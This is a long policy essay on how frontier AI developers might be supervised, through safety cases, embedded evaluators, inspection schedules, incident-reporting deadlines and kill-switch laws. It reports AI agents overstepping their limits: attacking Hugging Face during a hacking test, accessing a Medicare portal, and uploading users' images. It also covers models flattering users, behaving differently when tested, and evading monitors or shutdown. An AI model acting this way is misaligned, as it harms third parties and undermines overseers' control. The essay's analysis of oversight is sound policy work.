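$$E = p \times g \times A.$$

A bank with $200 million in home loans, a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss on each default should reserve $1.6 million. An insurer works out a premium in much the same way, and a regulator can use the same loan records to decide how much debt makes a loan too risky. All three need the probability of default, $p$, which they estimate from thousands of earlier loans.

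Nobody knows $p$, the probability of harm, for the worst AI risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No AI model is known to have caused harm on that scale. OpenAI therefore sets its thresholds by what a model can do, and experts judge how likely a capability is to lead to harm.

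Smaller incidents could provide a record, but it is thin so far. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents involving autonomous AI agents since 2022, and that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Those cases could be counted as 53 incidents or as one, and calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents attempted. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that differing tests and definitions of an incident make risks harder to compare between countries, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

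Nuclear engineers had almost no meltdowns to count when they began to calculate core damage frequency, so they estimated it from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators and the physics of what would follow. A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates, but its developer can measure such rates for the equipment around the model, for example how often a monitor misses a planted violation. Those rates would supply some of the terms in a similar calculation, provided the monitor does as well against a model that is trying to evade it.

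On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits that developers would cross only after they showed adequate safeguards. The first should test whether a developer can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To measure capability, OpenAI favors perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

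$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

The measure takes little computation, and a company can calculate it for every version. As a legal threshold it has serious weaknesses, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly concedes. Values are hard to compare between companies, and they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, also reports that OpenAI's published figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An inspector with access to the model could resolve this last problem by running the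 model on text the inspector chooses.

### Making the company argue its case

The main answer to this uncertainty is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also have to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The company, which knows the system best, would have to show that it is safe, instead of the inspector having to find the danger. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably unachievable and aims for an argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Its published examples are sketches, and a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

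Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types, and an update affects each type differently.

- **The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.** Any gain in ability can end this argument, so the company has to test again after further training or the addition of a tool.
- **Controls would stop it.** Evidence about isolation and monitoring can outlast many updates, until a version appears that might defeat the controls.
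- **The model is trustworthy even though it could do harm.** This depends on behavior, which post-training can alter in ways nobody intended, and on tests that the model may recognize.
- **Credible AI advisers judge it safe.** The argument is meant for much more powerful systems, and it moves the question to the advisers.

When a model changes every few weeks, a safety case based on controls is the easiest kind to keep current. It is also the kind an inspector can best verify, because testers can attack a control, such as an isolated network, and see whether it fails.

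OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documents would cover the model's training, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, logs of agents' activity would go into storage that nobody can alter, and developers would track whether models recognize tests and stop a run if this recognition exceeds a set level.

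The part of OpenAI's training safety guidelines most useful for keeping a case current is the procedure for handling problems. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. If staff find a new problem that may invalidate the case, such as a security hole, they must activate a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the technology site IT之家, reports that developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for instance into another model's training data. A fault in one model can thus reopen the case for another that the company had already approved.

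The guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, so they didn't cover a new tool in a live product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers. These reviews would still miss changes to a model that customers are already using, unless each update counts as a new release.

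In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose attaching measured indicators to the claims in a safety case, an approach borrowed from the self-driving car industry. Suppose one claim is that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, and its indicator is a success rate below 5% on a set of practice attacks. If an update raises the rate to 8%, software marks that claim and every conclusion that depends on it as unsupported, and people have to repair the argument or withdraw it. The rest of the case stands. This is a sensible answer to frequent updates, although it saves less work after general post-training, when most of the test results describe the old model. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument has to be right, because updating a bad one does not improve it.

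Old industries have produced bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and left many hazards unresolved. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that the safety cases AI alignment researchers have sketched fall well short of established practice in these older industries.

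OpenAI's guidelines include a defense against that kind of complacency. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. But they all work for the company and would feel the same pressure to launch. An outside inspector could learn a lot by reading the dissent reports first.

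### The comparison with banks in 2008

Supporters of supervision can reply that banks were opaque too. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had packaged home loans into securities, and those into further securities, until few people could say what they were worth. Value at risk (VaR), a measure banks used to estimate potential losses, was badly wrong because it relied on data from calm years. Supervisors kept inspecting banks despite these problems.

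A regulator need not understand everything before it starts, but bank examiners could find the information they lacked. With enough time, an analyst could trace every security to the underlying loans, borrowers, houses and payments. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies examined the 19 largest American bank companies for about ten weeks and announced that ten of them needed roughly $75 billion more capital. No number of staff could do the same for a frontier model in ten weeks, because the missing information isn't in any records they could examine. Financial losses also exposed errors in the banks' figures, whereas an AI company that misjudges a catastrophic risk may have no smaller losses to warn it first.

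Banks have behaved differently when they knew someone was measuring, and models have also behaved differently in tests. Lehman Brothers used an accounting device to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008, shortly before it failed. Employees did this deliberately and left emails about it, and a supervisor who saw daily figures might have noticed the dip. When a model behaves better in tests, there may be no employee who intended it and no emails for an inspector to find.

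After 2008, regulators required banks to hold more capital, partly to allow for risk measurements that turn out to be wrong. Reserves would pay for some harm from AI, but they cannot recover stolen model weights. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is to give the model fewer permissions, isolate it more strongly and release it more slowly than test scores alone would justify. An inspector can verify all three after an update, even when the update itself is hard to explain.

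## Choosing who inspects the company, and how often

An inspector needs a legal right to see the evidence. Lawmakers can attach that right to a model, to a use of a model, or to the company that builds and runs the model. Models and uses change every few weeks, while the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly.

### A model, a use or a company

Laws that regulate models usually decide which ones to cover by the computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this test went out of date almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to thinking for longer before it answered. A smaller version,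 o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

The computing power is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include generating artificial training data, or a training run that fails and has to restart. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, each use would add to the total.

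Laws about how AI is used cover far more people than laws about how it is developed. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI made decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

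One proposal would apply the law to companies, for example any that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. At regular intervals, each company would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or offering. Between those dates, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious added risk, whether it called the result a new model, a change to an old one or a new product.

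Frequent updates make this argument stronger. A careless decision inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight, while a drug already on the pharmacy shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. AI companies are like the bank in this respect. Someone at xAI changed Grok's behavior with one edit to the system prompt at 3:15 a.m., and a law about trained models would not have covered the edit. A company-wide law can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Someone who combined the two could do more harm than either model allows alone.

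They concede that their approach would miss small developers if dangerous abilities became cheap to reproduce. They worry less about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one and there are few frontier developers to watch.

It is harder to decide which decisions are "major". The company would have to judge whether a change is likely to bring a substantial gain, which is close to the judgment SB 53 requires with "substantially modified", and gradual changes to internal systems could escape it in the same way. So a company-based law determines who must answer to officials, but it still needs change control to determine which updates officials are told about.

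Recent proposals combine tests of model size and company finances. The July version of the FRONTIER Act starts with the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds financial tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Anthropic's own draft bill builds on a framework that would cover developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Either approach would cover few enough companies that each could have its own team of inspectors.

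### How supervisors of large banks work

Supervisors of a large bank spend most of their time reading its regular reports on business lines, risks and internal controls, looking for anything unusual. They also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask open questions about how the bank made particular decisions. Besides this light, constant monitoring, they conduct a smaller number of close examinations, each on one subject, such as loans for office buildings. A horizontal examination covers the same subject at several banks, so examiners can see which bank differs from the others.

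The largest banks have dedicated teams of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that stays with one bank learns its computer systems, its habits and which of its managers answer candidly. The team does not have to work on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) tends to station examiners at large banks, while British regulators mostly do not. The case for working on site is stronger at a nuclear plant, where much of what inspectors need to see is equipment.

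Wills adds that companies have some reason to mention problems early, because supervisors can choose how strict to be and a company that shares information readily can expect lighter treatment. He also expects supervisors to learn about abilities that a company has found but not announced, and about how it uses AI in its own work, which customers cannot see.

The same freedom lets supervisors wait too long, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, so an agency supervising AI companies should have to explain in writing any deadline it lets pass.

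### One update under supervision

Suppose a company plans a six-week update to the personality of a model it already sells, much like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update would train the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

In the first week, the company includes the planned change in its regular report. An examiner who has followed the model for a year asks what will stop it from learning to flatter people. Training needs no approval, so it starts on time. Over the next three weeks, the supervisors automatically receive test scores and alerts from the company's monitoring software. Employees begin to use the new version, and the supervisors check what it is allowed to do inside the company, such as changing code.

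In the fifth week, the supervisors read the test results and the testers' written comments. At this stage in 2025, OpenAI had good scores, but a few expert testers were uneasy. A supervisor would have known less about the model than those testers, but could have asked OpenAI to record why it was setting their doubts aside and to build a test for flattery before release.

In the sixth week the company releases the update to 1% of users and notifies the supervisors, who compare complaints with the log of changes. If the model does flatter people, the supervisors can ask every other frontier company to run the same test. Checking across companies may be the most useful part, because competitors do not usually share their failures in detail.

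The story is easy to write with hindsight, because a real team would see hundreds of vague comments from testers, and most of them would mean nothing. A more likely, modest benefit is that some doubts would reach someone who isn't responsible for a launch, without adding a fixed delay to every update. The team would also need to see plans and raw comments as they are written, and an auditor who visits once a year doesn't see them then.

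### The inspectors on offer

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or started at least eight arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | How often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors | Every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that each company hires | No fixed interval | Voluntary; companies agreed to hire by December 31 |
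| Anthropic's highest tier | Six METR staff | Continuing access | Announced in October |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four outside organizations | Apollo Research's team stays four months | Agreements signed on November 16 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Private organizations with a federal license | Continuing for the largest companies, plus a yearly audit | Introduced in July, since revised |
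| Body modeled on FINRA | The body's own examiners | Tests before deployment, audits throughout | Proposal |
| EU oversight of banks' suppliers | Teams led by EU financial authorities | Yearly plan, with inspections as needed | In force |

The White House accord is the broadest of the voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

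The dates came later, from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump announced in October. After a December 3 meeting, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, had suggested in October that auditors could report to the boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if officials had a legal right to the auditors' working papers, which the accord does not give them.

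Anthropic has gone furthest with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei promised them in September, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. By October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly dispute the removals without disclosing the removed information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

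OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad summary was published 72 days after the visit ended. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

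On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each covering a separate subject. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo's terms partly support him, because Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

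Two bills in Congress would make access a legal duty. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presents the SAFE AI Act as an end to companies writing their own rules. The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the current bills. They mainly object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic would launch about 23 models in that time at its recent pace of one every 24 days.

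Under the FRONTIER Act, private organizations licensed by a new Commerce Department official would do the inspections. The July version would require a very large developer to keep one of them on continuing assignment, with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own audits, which would have threatened Illinois's audits, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. Both bills may change again after January, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate.

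Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a private body that all American frontier developers would have to join, modeled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed similar plans. Thomas would have the body write binding rules, examine developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and test models meant only for internal use. A government agency would approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body stalled. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement against one another, since a rule may cost one developer much more than its rival.

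In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial authorities oversee technology companies that banks depend on. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a supplier for refusing. They cannot force the supplier to follow their recommendations, although national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend the service. An AI company could come under this law once enough banks relied on it directly. Inspectors would then check whether a bank could keep operating if the service failed or was hacked, and would have little reason to check whether the model could help build a weapon.

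### How many releases pass between visits

If inspectors visit every $T$ days and the company launches a model every $g$ days, about $T/g$ launches pass between visits. The average launch waits $T/2$ days for the next visit. An inspector who looks only at the current version can also miss a fault that comes and goes. If the fault lasts $d$ days and starts at a random moment, the chance that a visit falls within it is

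$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right).$$

The table uses Anthropic's 24-day pace and two faults from 2025: the GPT-4o update that was in full use for about three days, and a routing fault that took Anthropic 30 days to fix.

| Time between visits | Launches between visits | Average wait after a launch | Chance of catching a 3-day fault | Chance of catching a 30-day fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 15 | 6 months | 1% | 8% |
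| Six months | 8 | 3 months | 2% | 16% |
| Three months | 4 | 6 weeks | 3% | 33% |
| One month | 1 | 2 weeks | 10% | 100% |
| One week | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 days | 43% | 100% |

The launch counts are a minimum, since they leave out prompt edits, new tools and updates released under an existing model name. Even weekly inspections would miss the overly flattering version of GPT-4o more often than not, so no realistic inspection schedule can reliably catch the shortest failures.

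Records change the calculation. A yearly auditor who can read a complete log of changes, test results and complaints does not need to be present when something goes wrong. The finding will be late, six months on average, but it may still expose a bad habit. Suppose an auditor examines the files on five of the year's 15 launches, chosen at random, and the company skipped its own safety tests on three. The chance that the auditor picks at least one of those three is

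$$1 - \frac{\binom{12}{5}}{\binom{15}{5}} = 1 - \frac{792}{3003} \approx 74\%.$$

If the company skipped the tests only once, the chance is 33%. An annual audit is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a company generally follows its own procedures, but it is poorly suited to catching one dangerous update. Illinois's audits will be useful if auditors use them to check general compliance. Lawmakers who want someone to notice individual updates need an inspection team that stays at the company, or a rule that officials are automatically notified when something changes.

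### Capture and who pays

Regulatory capture can come from money or from habit. A supervisor who hopes for a job at the company may avoid making enemies there, and one who spends every day with its engineers may come to see risks as they do, even if nobody offers anything in return. The main drawback of dedicated teams compared with visiting auditors is that constant contact makes this second kind of capture more likely.

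Under the current arrangements, the company also chooses its evaluators and sometimes pays them, which is a simpler conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays directly for the work, which is led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems right and would be easy to write into a contract or a law.

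Companies also influence what evaluators hear. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff need those conversations to be protected. METR has asked for private staff interviews, and a statute could guarantee them, which a contract between the company and its evaluator probably cannot.

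In his longer article on supervision, Wills lists remedies that bank and nuclear regulators use against capture. They include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job in the industry, and having another organization review their work. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly report to Congress on whether the licensed organizations are still independent.

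Some of these remedies suit AI badly. At its present pace, Anthropic would launch about 76 models during a five-year rotation. Shorter rotations would bring in new supervisors sooner, but a supervisor who moves from one AI company to a rival takes along knowledge of the first, and companies already fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets. Outside review did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, where the Federal Reserve's own reviewers kept praising the supervision. Horizontal examinations look more promising because they let officials compare companies without moving anyone permanently. For example, if four developers test for flattery and a fifth doesn't, the team assigned to the fifth has to explain why it never asked about such tests.

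Pay is the easier problem, at least in theory. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows ordinary civil servants to earn. Paying a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year, or 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 billion that a developer just at the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold spends on AI development each year. Thomas would fund his industry body with a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. He admits that Congress could give a government agency the same money and freedom to hire, but thinks it is unlikely to. Wills suggests that agencies can partly make up for lower pay by offering public service and real authority, which will attract some people but perhaps not enough.

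### Too few evaluators

Even with enough money, there may not be enough people. Giving each of five frontier companies a team the size of those the Federal Reserve used in 2014 would take 75 to 100 supervisors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). With a new model every 24 days, six people have about 100 working days among them per model, including the time they need for everything else they examine.

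The pilot at OpenAI is the best evidence on the other side, since two researchers with deep access found serious weaknesses in three weeks. But a team that small cannot say much about the parts it had no time to examine, and METR's staff are also spread thin because METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Supporters of private evaluators think demand for evaluations will attract people to do them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market that could attract former engineers from the big AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. A market would probably produce more evaluators than the civil service could hire, but if developers choose among them, the most lenient may get the most work. Having the licensing agency assign evaluators to companies would remove this incentive to be lenient and keep most of the gain in supply.

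Supervisors could use AI to help review a company's logs and training changes, much as financial regulators already use software to search enormous numbers of stock trades for signs of manipulation. This works when the data have a standard form, so AI companies would first have to agree on one. Someone would also have to check the software, especially if it runs on a model from one of the supervised companies.

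### Secrets and discretion

Every outsider with access to a company gives spies another way in. The usual answer is to keep the most sensitive work on the premises. At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood had an escort and used company devices that never left the building. Supervisors could likewise examine a model's weights at the company without taking a copy.

But limits on access can keep evaluators from finding problems. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR. Withholding the first two seems reasonable, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a design choice can affect how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read. An evaluator who may not ask about the design could miss why monitoring has become less reliable. Government supervisors who hold security clearances and face criminal penalties for leaks could reasonably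 be given more access than private evaluators.

Discretion also lets supervisors treat companies unequally or ask for too much, and it can leave a company unsure how to comply. For example, the White House's framework for reviewing AI models is unpublished, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A developer outside that group could not tell what requirements its model would have to meet.

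The normal protections are published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Thomas would let a developer appeal to the industry body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. But appeals are slow, and a company that expects to replace its model within weeks will usually give in to an informal request rather than wait for a court. Officials could then have a lot of power without issuing a decision that anyone can review. A supervisor should therefore have to record every request to change or delay a release, including informal ones, and publish the record once the model has been replaced.

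## Reporting failures, halting a model and restoring an earlier version

Inspectors who work inside a company will still miss some dangerous updates, because nobody can predict every effect of further training. After a failure, officials can require the company to report what happened, stop running the model or restore an earlier version. How well these measures work depends on how soon someone notices the failure and how much of the damage can still be reversed.

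### What starts the clock

Nuclear operators, banks and defense contractors must all report failures, but their deadlines start at different points. A nuclear plant must report some events, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within eight hours of their occurrence. A bank must report a serious computer failure or attack within 36 hours of determining that one has happened. A defense contractor must report a cyberattack on systems that hold sensitive military information within 72 hours of discovering it.

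The rules for frontier AI all resemble the bank's and the contractor's, since they count from what the company knows.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk | In force since January 2026 |
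| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |

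The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the code. The code specifies the number of days, and also requires progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

During the debate on SB 53, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the 15-day reporting deadline as running from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. The difference matters a great deal when a company finds out late.

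SB 53 also limits which incidents companies must report. It covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls is covered if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's database without hurting anyone might therefore not be reportable. In November 2026 an expert panel recommended changes to California's law. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strict AI rules, says the changes would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

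### Two incidents that OpenAI learned of late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and Semafor reported that it told the public that same week. If OpenAI told officials at the same time, it was well within California's 15-day reporting deadline and probably met New York's 72-hour deadline.

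The other case took much longer to report. On June 18 an OpenAI model accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on September 10, 84 days after the access.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| OpenAI learned of it | July 20 | August |
| OpenAI disclosed or reported it | By July 23 | September 10 |
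| Last day under a 15-day deadline | August 4 | Between August 16 and September 15 |
| Last day under a 48-hour deadline | July 22 | Between August 3 and September 2 |

The time before officials hear of an incident has two parts,

$$t = d + r,$$

where $d$ is the time the company takes to discover the incident and $r$ the time it then takes to report it. A deadline that runs from discovery limits only $r$. In the Medicare case $d$ was between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Even with a 48-hour deadline, officials might have waited 46 to 76 days. With a 15-day deadline the longest wait would have been 59 to 89 days. The shorter deadline saves 13 days, or between 15% and 22% of the total.

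California's panel nevertheless proposed shortening $r$ from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would help in a case like Hugging Face, where an attacker might still have been active and other platforms needed a warning. It does nothing about late discovery and may even encourage it slightly, because a company that searches its logs less carefully finds and reports fewer incidents, and so looks safer in the statistics.

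A reactor operator can meet a reporting deadline that starts when the event occurs because staff watch the plant's instruments around the clock. AI companies do not yet have equally reliable instruments, and it would be unfair to fine a company for not reporting an incident it could not have known about. Regulators could instead set a standard for detection. For example, evaluators could stage harmless escapes by AI agents, without warning the monitoring staff, and record how long the staff take to notice. If they usually took three days and a real incident then went unnoticed for two months, officials would have good grounds to ask why.

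Reports from victims can also shorten $d$. Hugging Face knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If that office passed on credible reports immediately and required every frontier developer to check its logs within a day or two, the company responsible would find out sooner.

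The California Legislature exempted developers' failure reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it also means that when one developer reports a weakness, others with the same weakness may not hear about it unless officials warn them.

### Who could order a model to stop

Officials who receive a report need a separate power to act on it. In its survey of laws through June 2026, CSIS found little support for a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. The kill switch was among the most controversial provisions of California's SB 1047 in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. The attack on Hugging Face revived the idea within days.

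Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To demand measures against a risk, it must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. A request for a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The law sets no timetable, and officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company that ignores the request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power seems better suited to a model with a lasting defect than to an emergency.

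In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a faster one. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported it on July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

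- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by a model kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while the company sought reconsideration. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company that just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million a year.

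The bill does not count any of the four incidents if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", a gap its sponsors may not have intended. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's systems, but OpenAI could argue that it still was. The exemption should end wherever a test affects anyone who did not agree to take part.

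Another objection, raised in The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. In June, the administration had already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and it did not publish a clear reason. The bill would at least require a finding, a report to Congress and a route to court.

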